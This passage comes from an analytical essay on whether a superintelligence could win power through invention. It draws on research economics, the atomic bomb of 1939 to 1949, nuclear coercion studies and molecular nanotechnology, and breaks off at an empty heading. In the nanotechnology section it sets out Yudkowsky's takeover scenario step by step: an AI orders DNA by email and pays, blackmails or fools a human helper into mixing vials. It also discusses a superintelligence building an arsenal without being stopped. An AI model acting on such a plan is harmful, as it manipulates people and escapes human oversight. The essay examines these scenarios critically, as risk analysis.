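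Stand-ins for real tests can also mislead. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the program fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. An inventor who optimised a design against a flawed simulation could do very well in the simulation and still produce something that fails in practice. This objection is strongest for inventions whose success depends on people, and much weaker for a bridge or a lens.

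The case for substitution is strongest in AI research, where a test is a computation. Sceptics say that faster progress there would soon run out of computing power for experiments. They calculate the limit using the same kind of average as Jones, with thinking and computing as two equally important inputs. If computing stays fixed and thinking becomes unlimited, research can speed up by at most 2 times when *θ* is −1, about 6 times when it is −0.4, and about 100 times when it is −0.15. Economists' estimates of *θ* from other industries cover roughly that range.

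Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, finds any ceiling below 10 implausible. The economists mostly studied roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, and they counted additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the bad ones early. More efficient AI programs would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments would grow along with the amount of thinking. Research can also reach the same goal by several routes, so the least constrained route may matter more than the most constrained.

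A commenter on the essay showed that the formula gives odd results when the starting point changes. The commenter imagined one slow researcher, Bob, with all of today's computing power to himself. With a *θ* of about −0.4, the formula implies that even billions of superintelligences could make progress only a few times faster than Bob. Real AI companies are already far faster than that. Luuk's ceiling has the same weakness because it also depends on today's researchers being a meaningful baseline.

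These arguments do not carry over neatly to physical inventions. A better theory of cells does not make them grow faster. Davidson himself says that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of running smaller experiments, and that it would gain much less from improving every part of the process.

### Running tests side by side

When tests are slow, an inventor can run many at once, which helps both people and machines and can narrow the gap between them. The earlier project needed 30 productive tests at ten days each. If each finding builds on the one before, and an ordinary researcher has ten laboratories that choose their tests independently, at least one laboratory will succeed in about 88% of rounds. The project then takes about 34 rounds, or 342 days. The superintelligence took 330 days with one laboratory and ran about 33 tests, while the ten laboratories ran about 340. With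 ten laboratories each, the superintelligence would need about 300 days and would be about 1.1 times as fast as the researcher, down from 4.8 times with one laboratory each.

An opponent with money and laboratories could therefore make up for much of the intelligence it lacks, at least where each test is cheap. But this project takes at least 300 days however many laboratories work on it, because its 30 findings have to be made in order.

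The economist Phil Trammell thinks that models of technological progress have neglected the limits on doing research in parallel. In Jones's formula, for example, doubling the research budget doubles the rate of progress, however large the budget already is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many improvements at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

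Coordination also limits how much AI researchers can speed up progress. A million of them are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can combine their results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". If it improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, research can accelerate as much as the usual models predict. If it falls behind but still improves faster than technology in general, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

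Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share their notes instantly, so they should be much easier to coordinate than people. They can also become smarter, not just more numerous. But copies of today's models tend to share the same biases, which makes a large group of them less useful than its size suggests. How far research can run in parallel is an empirical question, and as Trammell says, researchers have barely studied it.

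Parallel testing also costs money. Luuk points out that running many experiments at once requires equipment and permission. A superintelligence working for a government might get both, but one acting on its own might again have to rely on persuasion to get them. Robots may lower the cost of such experiments, but they don't speed up cell division.

### Do the gains grow or shrink?

A minimum test time limits how often an inventor can repeat the cycle of designing, testing and improving, but not how much each round achieves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what happens when each generation of AI builds a better one. If every round takes at least some fixed time, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, because only finitely many rounds fit into it. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each round takes a year and adds the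 square of the current level, capability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in five years.

Nobody knows whether real research could follow such a rule for long. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that in finite natural systems, obstacles usually slow this kind of growth well before it becomes uncontrollable, producing an S-shaped curve. The best-known evidence on technology in general suggests that the same amount of effort achieves less over time.

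That evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). They model growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, adjusted for how effectively they work, and find that productivity is falling sharply in almost every area they examine. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimate that research effort across the United States has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, as quoted by Relihan in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management.

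If AI multiplied effective research effort by six and effort then stayed at that level, progress would at first run at six times today's pace. The pace would halve with every 13 years' worth of progress, measured at today's rate. By a rough calculation, it would fall to three times today's pace after about three years and return to today's pace after about 16, by which time the world would have made some 34 years' worth of progress. That is a large gain but not an explosion. A lasting acceleration would require AI that kept getting better or more numerous.

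Harder ideas also make intelligence more valuable relative to the alternatives. In Luuk's model, ideas get harder to find when *r* falls. If *r* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, an ordinary researcher needs about 275 tests instead of 158 to finish a project, while the superintelligence still needs about 33.

Some economists reject the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that firms on average get more patents for a given amount of research than they used to. Patents are also about as strongly correlated with growth in labour productivity as before. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* concludes that markets have become worse at turning good inventions into productivity.

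A patent count is a weak measure of ideas, since firms may be patenting smaller ones, and it does not explain why chips needed so many more researchers. If the reply is still right about the wider economy, discovery would be easier than Bloom and colleagues suggest. That would help the invention argument, but inventions would still have trouble reaching the market, where inventors have to win over customers, investors and regulators. This trouble would matter less for a weapon that its inventor used directly.

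### Which limits can an inventor remove?

All these models treat some input as fixed, at least for a while. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests a broader list of things that limit the returns to intelligence, but argues that intelligence can get around many of them in time.

| Limit | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get round it |
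|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at fixed speeds | Develop laboratory-dish experiments that replace animal tests |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the accelerator data to choose between theories | Help build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | Invent tools for precise measurement and intervention |
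| Constraints from people | Laws require clinical trials, and habits change slowly | Improve the trial system or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times faster with many more talented researchers. A few people make a large share of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some could also have come much earlier, and seem to have been delayed because nobody had thought of the idea. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

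Such cases are easy to find in hindsight, and others point the opposite way. Luuk's example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. They had the idea and spent 48 years waiting for evidence. A smarter physicist in 1964 could not have detected the particle without an accelerator, but might have found a quicker way to build one.

In a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter asked how anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these limits. Nobody can be confident of that, but the invention argument also depends on the superintelligence finding a way in time. A new accelerator or a replacement for animal tests might make research much faster ten years from now, but it has to be built and checked at today's speed. Some remedies also require the skills that invention was meant to make unnecessary,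 as when changing the rules for clinical trials requires persuading the people who make them.

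## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of theory leading to a decisive new weapon. Physicists worked out that a bomb was possible before anyone had the material for one, and the United States used it within seven years of the discovery of nuclear fission. No other country had one for the next four years. The case therefore shows how far thinking could replace testing and manufacturing, and how far a new weapon could replace persuasion.

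### From fission to Hiroshima

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called hopes of harnessing the atom's energy "moonshine". Five years later in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms break in two when neutrons strike them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that this process, which Frisch named fission, releases a huge amount of energy. It also releases neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction.

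The American project began slowly, as Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history. Albert Einstein's letter warning of "extremely powerful bombs" reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, and the government provided its first money, $6,000, in February 1940. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences expected a bomb in 1945 at the earliest. Two months later a British report with specific plans for building one in about two years changed minds in Washington.

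Roosevelt approved full-scale factories on 28 December 1942, shortly after Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The Manhattan Project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American planes dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. By early 1946 the two attacks had killed about 210,000 people.

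Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, and Roosevelt took about four of them to commit to building the factories. A superintelligence might have shortened those four years a great deal, since much of the delay came because experts were unsure whether a bomb would work. It would have had less influence over the two and a half years of building that followed.

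### What the money paid for

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars.

| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
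| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) estimates that about 80% of the project's spending went to plants for producing bomb material and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. The material was expensive because only a rare form of uranium was suitable, and it was hard to separate from the common form, which is chemically identical. One separating machine of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to produce a gram.

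The workforce was divided in much the same way. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, with at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many workers soon left, so the project had employed roughly half a million people by the end of the war. Wellerstein thinks German scientists were not too far behind in understanding the physics, but Germany never came close to starting an industrial programme.

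If a superintelligence had done all the work of Los Alamos and the other research for free, the bomb project would have cost less than 8% less. But this figure understates what better thinking could have saved, because researchers also had to choose which factories to build.

### Which surprises could a better reasoner have foreseen?

Los Alamos settled the design of the uranium weapon in February 1945. The Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design* reports that confidence in it was so high that a test before combat seemed unnecessary, so its first full explosion was over Hiroshima. This was an impressive success for theory, though the scientists had also measured uranium's properties and tried out prototypes in the field. Material was also scarce. In August 1944 the project expected to have one uranium bomb by August 1945 and only one or two more by the end of that year, so a test could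 have used up the only one available.

The theory was also less exact than that decision suggests. The estimate of how much material a bomb would need doubled during 1942, and in July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, warned that it had tripled. In late 1944 the theorists expected the first weapon to explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and by the following spring they had raised the estimate to 5,000. The bomb tested in July 1945 did explode, as they had predicted, but with the force of about 18,600 tons, almost four times their spring estimate.

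Plutonium caused a much worse surprise. Los Alamos had planned a plutonium weapon that worked the same way as the uranium one, and early hardware trials went well. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor for a long time would probably become contaminated with another form of the element, which could make the weapon fail. According to the Department of Energy, measurements on plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed the problem in 1944. On 17 July the laboratory abandoned the design. Oppenheimer reorganised the staff around a much harder alternative, which seemed unlikely to work at the time and which they did not trust without a full test.

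A better reasoner could have foreseen that the uranium weapon would work, as the scientists at Los Alamos did, and that plutonium might cause trouble, as Seaborg did. But it probably could not have calculated how serious the trouble would be, because the physics of 1943 was not good enough. Somebody had to make plutonium in a reactor, extract it and measure it.

Better judgement could still have reduced the damage. Los Alamos had given the alternative design a low priority, and the two men responsible for it did not get along. Progress picked up after the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943 and suggested an approach that was expected to use less material and have bombs ready sooner. If one visitor could help that much, a superintelligence could presumably have helped more, and earlier. The laboratory would then have had a good replacement when the bad news arrived. It would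 have wasted less time between tests, but it would still have needed the measurement.

Another surprise came in September 1944, when the first large reactor at Hanford ran for a few hours and then gradually shut itself down. One of the products of fission was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had included many spare fuel tubes, although some scientists complained that this was too cautious. Using the spare tubes solved the problem, which the engineers had not predicted. A superintelligence could also prepare for problems it can't predict, but it would have to build more than it expects to need.

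### Four years of monopoly

Japan surrendered on 14 August 1945, eight days after Hiroshima. It is hard to tell how much the bomb contributed, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, between the two atomic attacks. Japan's leaders had hoped Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. Japan was also close to defeat. The US Navy had cut its supply lines, and a single firebomb raid on Tokyo in March had killed nearly 100,000 people. The United States also conceded that the emperor could stay on under Allied authority.

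Some historians think the bomb was the main reason for Japan's surrender, while others, such as Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, give more weight to the Soviet attack. The timing doesn't show which mattered more, because the bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack came within three days of each other. Even if the bomb was decisive, it worked by changing the minds of leaders who still had a large army and could have fought on.

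The monopoly achieved less against the Soviet Union. News of the July test encouraged President Truman to refuse Stalin's demands over Turkey and the Mediterranean. But Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, and he reacted calmly to Truman's hint about a powerful new weapon. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and offered to give up its bombs in stages once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans could use their monopoly to force other countries to accept the plan. The United States could not force the Soviet Union to accept it, and by early 1947 the proposal was dead.

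In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, even though it had no atomic bomb and the United States did. The Americans sent bombers to Britain, but West Berlin survived because Western planes flew in food and coal for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have stopped Soviet forces from shooting the planes down, but it did not prevent the blockade or end it quickly.

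The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had predicted in 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years, which was nearly right. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb could work, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been sending them secrets from inside the American project. The secrets saved them some research but little of the huge industrial effort. Wellerstein mentions estimates that this effort took about 600,000 people, slightly more than the Americans had used.

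### Why a threat has to persuade

A weapon that its owner uses to threaten people does not remove the need for persuasion. The target has to believe that refusing will bring harm and that giving in will prevent it. Suppose giving in would cost the target *C* and an attack would cost it *H*. It expects an attack with probability *p* if it refuses and *r* if it gives in. If it simply minimises its expected loss, it gives in when

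*C* < (*p* − *r*)*H*

If the target would lose 10 units by giving in and 50 in a conventional attack, the threat works only if refusing raises the chance of attack by more than 20 percentage points. If a nuclear attack would destroy 1,000 units, a rise of more than one point is enough. More destructive weapons can make persuasion much easier, but they may also lower *p*, because the target doubts that anyone would destroy a city over a minor dispute. No threat works if *p* and *r* are equal, so people who expected a hostile superintelligence to kill them whatever they did would have no reason to obey it.

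The size of the demand also matters. Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from doing something, while compellence aims to make it change course, often by giving up something it already has. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that weapons suited to preventing a catastrophe are not necessarily suited to extracting concessions.

### Do nuclear weapons help states coerce?

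Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence. They think compellent threats work best when the state making them could seize what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons destroy territory rather than capture it, and using them would do enormous political damage to the state that did so.

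Their later book tests this on 210 compellent threats. As the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* reports, states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16% of the time. The nuclear states succeeded 10 times and would have succeeded about 16 times at the other states' rate, a difference of about six cases, which is too few to establish that the bomb makes threats weaker. But the figures don't show the large advantage one might expect from a monopoly. They mostly measure the effect of owning nuclear weapons, because states have rarely made explicit nuclear threats, as *Standoffs*, a chapter of the book, explains.

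*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) provides the main evidence on the other side. Kroenig treats a nuclear crisis as a contest over who will take the greater risk, and expects the side with the larger arsenal to hold out longer because it has less to lose in a war. He studied 52 cases of one state facing another, from 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, and found that states with nuclear superiority won more often. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter that also covers 52 cases, states with superiority were over ten times more likely than their opponents to achieve their basic goals.

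Higgins points out in *Survivability Not Superiority* that Kroenig's 52 cases amount to only 26 pairs of states, because each pair appears twice, once from each side. In this reanalysis, the ability to strike back after absorbing an attack was consistently associated with winning. Kroenig wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that his result holds up under many checks and rests on a long-established dataset. Sechser and Fuhrmann responded, in Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, that the stronger and weaker sides in the 20 crises prevailed at similar rates.

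The two studies partly measure different things. According to *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Kroenig's crisis data do not separate compellence from deterrence, so a state could count as a winner for defending what it had. Kroenig also mainly compares states that both have nuclear weapons, which provides little evidence about a monopoly like the one of 1945 to 1949. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that nuclear crises work in different ways, so the results are sensitive to which cases researchers choose and how they classify them. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, where it is debatable which side was the challenger.

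A more basic problem is that stronger states may demand more. If a strong state demands 90% of a disputed territory, a weak one demands 30%, and each succeeds half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains three times as much on average. A contributor to Duck of Minerva used an example like this to argue that success rates cannot measure the bargaining power of nuclear weapons. The argument is sound and considerably weakens Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion, but nuclear states still often fail to get what they demand.

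Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that states usually know about each other's weapons before a crisis begins, and those that expect to lose stay out of it. The remaining crises are between well-matched opponents, so the balance of weapons does not predict who will win. But when a threat takes the target by surprise, as one based on a new invention might, the target has had no chance to stay out, and a large nuclear advantage should help. In a 2024 draft of the study, they found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time overall.

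A weapon that a superintelligence invented in secret would surprise its target, as the bomb surprised Japan in 1945, so the historical averages may underestimate what it could achieve the first time. The superintelligence would still have to convince its target, and might need to demonstrate a weapon nobody had heard of. American officials considered demonstrating the bomb to Japan but decided against it, partly because the bomb might fail to explode.

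### Acting instead of threatening

One could reply that the monopoly achieved little because American leaders held back. A superintelligence without their scruples could have attacked Soviet cities and laboratories instead of making threats, and would not have needed to convince anyone there. Some people at the time, including von Neumann, favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

The reply is right that force can replace persuasion when the aim is only to destroy, but in the 1940s the bomb alone did not provide enough force. Brookings counts four bombs built by August 1945, including the one tested in July and one that nobody used. Japan had gone on fighting after conventional raids on many of its cities, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated a country as large as the Soviet Union. A longer campaign would have required more bombs, air bases, and factory workers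 and aircrews willing to keep going. An attacker without such people would have had to persuade them or replace them with machines.

An attacker who wanted to rule the Soviet Union or use its industry would also have needed its people's cooperation. The reply is therefore strongest for a superintelligence that already has automated factories and a large arsenal, and does not need anyone's help afterwards. It could do without threats, but it would first have to get the factories and build the arsenal without being stopped.

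### The four questions

The bomb's inventors worked out the basic idea, and a good deal more, by thought alone. The British report of 1941 drew on calculations that Frisch and the physicist Rudolf Peierls made when nobody had enough separated uranium to test them. Theory was much less reliable for predicting the properties of plutonium, and it was little help in foreseeing what would go wrong inside the factories.

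**How much testing did the bomb need?** The project ran only one full test of a weapon, but its factories needed constant trial and error. To save time, it skipped the small pilot plants that engineers would normally build first, and this led to breakdowns. At one uranium plant, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets, and the first four production units did not run together until four months after the deadline. Plutonium production was slow even when it went fairly well. Los Alamos received its first delivery from Hanford in February 1945, about 17 months after construction of the first reactor complex began. A cleverer designer could have avoided some mistakes, but not most of those 17 months.

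Developing the bomb cost far more than the experts expected. In November 1941 a scientific committee thought that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. The three separation plants had cost about $1 billion by the end of 1945. Part of the expense came from building several kinds of plant at once, because nobody knew which method would work. Someone who had known in 1942 that plutonium would succeed could have skipped the uranium plants and saved over half the project's total cost. That would have saved much more than getting all the research for free, but the plutonium plant at Hanford would still have cost $390 million.

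**What forecasting and persuasion did it still require?** The inventors succeeded even though some of their forecasts were wrong. Fear of a German bomb drove the early work, yet Germany was nowhere near having one. They did have to persuade people. The economist Alexander Sachs needed two meetings to interest Roosevelt in Einstein's letter. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, appealed to DuPont's patriotism to get the plutonium plant built, and Oppenheimer spent three months travelling the country to recruit scientists. Once Roosevelt had agreed, though, the project could hire most of its workers without telling them what they were making, and many found out from the radio after Hiroshima. A superintelligence might hire people the same way, if it had the money or a backer as powerful as Roosevelt.

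## Molecular nanotechnology: designing from theory alone

The Manhattan Project employed about half a million people because it had to produce rare materials in huge factories. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build things from cheap materials, one molecule at a time, and could also build copies of themselves. If a superintelligence could design such a machine by thought alone and obtain one working copy, it would then have little need for factories, workers or money. Nobody has built one, so most of the argument is about what theory can establish without experiments.

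### Drexler's proposal

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea of molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and gave detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random until some react. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them together in exactly the right place, a process he called mechanosynthesis. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, he imagines a "nanofactory", perhaps the size of a desktop, that would make objects from data files, much as 3D printers do. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists natural gas, propane and acetylene as possible raw materials. The products would be made of diamond or similar materials, whose stiffness helps hold atoms in place.

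The technology would be so powerful because its machines could copy themselves. Drexler calculated that very small factories could double in number every hour. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 3.5 trillionths of a gram. If a machine of that weight copied itself every hour, and its copies did the same, there would be about four tonnes of them after 60 hours and about 4,000 tonnes ten hours later. Their growth would slow when they ran short of energy or raw materials, which is also why algae have not covered the Earth, even though they can double in less than a day.

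This would be the strongest form of the invention argument. The builders of the atomic bomb needed the support of a president and a chemical company, and its owners then had to make threats that other governments believed. The owner of a self-copying machine could start with a speck of material and a few helpers, and would need nobody's consent once the machine worked.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

Yudkowsky (2008) sketched how an AI might get from pure thought to this technology in about a week:

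1. It learns to design proteins that do particular jobs.
2. It emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order.
3. It finds a person online who will receive the vials and mix the contents.
4. The proteins assemble themselves into a primitive machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker.
5. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

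He presented this as one plan he had come up with himself, and expected an AI to find a better one. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that week.

The third step requires persuasion. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could pay the helper, blackmail them or fool them with a cover story. This is a modest demand, since people often accept odd jobs for money and the AI could ask more than one person. If each of ten people had only a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is about 89%, provided they decided independently and none raised the alarm. The step therefore fits the invention argument, which assumes no more than the persuasive skill of a capable human. The scenario still depends on someone's cooperation at the start. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly write in their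 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first.

Yudkowsky repeated the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), this time with diamond-like machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. He called it a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He also argued that a much smarter mind could learn from much less evidence than people need. An AI would have to build nanotechnology without long practice, he wrote, because letting it fail a million times first would be impractical.

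Yudkowsky and Soares discuss testing more explicitly in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement. They guess that a superintelligence could develop the technology because the problem seems to be mostly one of thinking, and they don't expect testing to take very long. They say their case does not depend on this guess, and the book's takeover story does not involve machines that can place atoms at will.

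### What has happened since 2008

Some readers of the original scenario doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how a protein folds. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Researchers have since used AI to design new proteins and whole genomes for simple viruses, but the later steps in the scenario have not advanced as quickly.

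| Step | State of progress in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Predict a protein's shape | Largely solved for single proteins |
| Design a protein for a chosen job | Works for many jobs, but researchers still make and test several candidates |
| Order DNA or proteins by email | Already routine in 2008 |
| Find a person to mix the vials | Needs only ordinary persuasion |
| Make a protein machine that builds things other than proteins to order | No public demonstration |
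| Use it to make stiffer, more precise machines | No public demonstration |
| Make those machines copy themselves | No public demonstration outside living cells |

Yudkowsky counted his week from the point when a fast superintelligence could solve protein folding. AlphaFold is a specialised tool, not a superintelligence, so the six years since 2020 do not refute him. He was right, against his critics, that intelligence could solve protein folding.

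But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years; it did not work out protein shapes from the laws of physics. No comparable collection exists for machines that place atoms on diamond, because almost nobody has done the experiments. AlphaFold's success is therefore good evidence that AI can extract a great deal from existing data, but much weaker evidence that it could succeed without any.

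### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of the proposal was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he wrote that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world" (quoted in Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). He gave two reasons. The "fat fingers" problem is that a machine's fingers must be made of atoms too, so the fingers needed to control a reaction would not all fit. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the finger moving it and not come off.

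Drexler replied in an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation he co-founded. He wrote that his machines would neither have nor need such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, already bring molecules together in the right positions, and so do ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. The letter led to an exchange between the two men, which the chemistry magazine C&EN published in December 2003 as the *Drexler Smalley Debate*.

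Smalley then argued instead that controlling a reaction takes "something very much like an enzyme" (quoted by the blogger bhauth in *grey goo is unlikely*). He said that enzymes work in water, and that machines that need water could not make most of the things Drexler had promised. Drexler answered that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water (reprinted by the Foresight Institute in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, 2004).

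Drexler made the stronger case on whether such machines are possible in principle. Chemists carry out many controlled reactions without water, and every bacterium is a self-copying system of molecular machines. Freitas and Merkle point out that both of Smalley's original objections concern mechanosynthesis, not self-copying. But Drexler's examples were all soft machines working in water, so they could not show that a dry, diamond-building machine would work. Stickiness turned out to be a real problem when researchers began designing the tools for one.

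### Ten months with diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, began in the early 2000s and hoped to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, describes what happened to the project.

One of the project's papers reports simulations of a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Lowering the tool was easy, because bonding to the surface released about 3 electronvolts of energy (breaking a typical chemical bond takes a few electronvolts). Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and ripping the carbon pair back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. Two tools that touched could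 also fuse, and a tool could pick up stray hydrogen from its neighbour and become useless.

In a later simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal doubts this result because the carbon would have to end up in the higher-energy state. A commenter on the essay suggested that the first calculation had left out the energy of vibrating atoms. Nobody was able to do an experiment, which could have settled the question.

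Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Moriarty told titotal by email that the team needed images of the surface to see whether it had placed any atoms, and that diamond surfaces are extremely hard to image. The team moved to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch, but never placed carbon on diamond. In related work, another group moved chosen silicon atoms by mechanical force alone in 2003, and a British team later built a molecular arm that uses changes in acidity to pick up a molecule and put it down elsewhere.

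titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Rintamaki, in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (updated in 2024), is more hopeful about the theory. He thinks that Drexler's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines would be slower or weaker than the book suggests, but he too finds only a handful of relevant published experiments. A commenter on titotal's essay knew of at least two private companies pursuing the goal.

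Another commenter objected that all this concerns near-term human research and has little bearing on a superintelligence. That is partly right, since we can learn little from a small, underfunded project about how fast a much larger and smarter effort would go. But the project does show what kind of obstacle such an effort would meet. The theorists had worked for years on how to place the atoms, and the project stopped because nobody could see whether the atoms were in place.

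### Can simulation replace the experiments?

Physicists have known the equations that govern molecules since the 1920s, but nobody can solve them exactly for anything large. A full description of *n* electrons is a function of 3*n* coordinates. Storing it on a grid with only ten points per coordinate would take 10³ⁿ numbers. For the ten electrons in a water molecule, that is 10³⁰.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common, density functional theory, describes the electrons only by their density at each point in space. That density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, but the method also needs a formula whose exact form nobody knows.

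Small errors in energy can matter a great deal. Suppose a tool can cause either the reaction its designer wants or an unwanted one, and the unwanted one needs an extra energy Δ*E* to get started. The odds in favour of the right reaction are then roughly

e^(Δ*E*/*kT*)

where *kT*, a measure of the energy of random heat, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. If the calculation of Δ*E* is wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, the predicted odds are wrong by a factor of nearly 50. If it is wrong by 0.2, they are wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

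An engineer can deal with this by leaving a wide margin. If the calculated Δ*E* is a full electronvolt, the odds remain better than ten trillion to one even if the calculation is off by 0.2. Drexler took a similar approach. For example, he analysed a computer made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 its behaviour was easier to calculate than that of an electronic one. A superintelligence could search a huge number of designs for those where the approximations are safe, which is the best reason to think it could make a lot of progress by thought alone.

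It would need very wide margins, because a machine has many parts. One of Drexler's designs is a gear with about 3,500 atoms. If a nanofactory placed the atoms one at a time with 99.9% accuracy, only about 3% of the gears would come out perfect. With one error per million placements, 99.7% of them would be perfect. The margins also protect only against reactions the designer has thought of. The tool simulations revealed two ways for tools to spoil each other, but only because the researchers checked what would happen when tools met.

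Computing time is a smaller obstacle. titotal notes that high-quality simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. A commenter replied that this is not long for an AI that can wait, and machine-learning models can now imitate many such calculations much faster. But a model trained on approximate calculations also learns their errors, so somebody still has to compare its predictions with measurements of real molecules.

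### Getting more from each test

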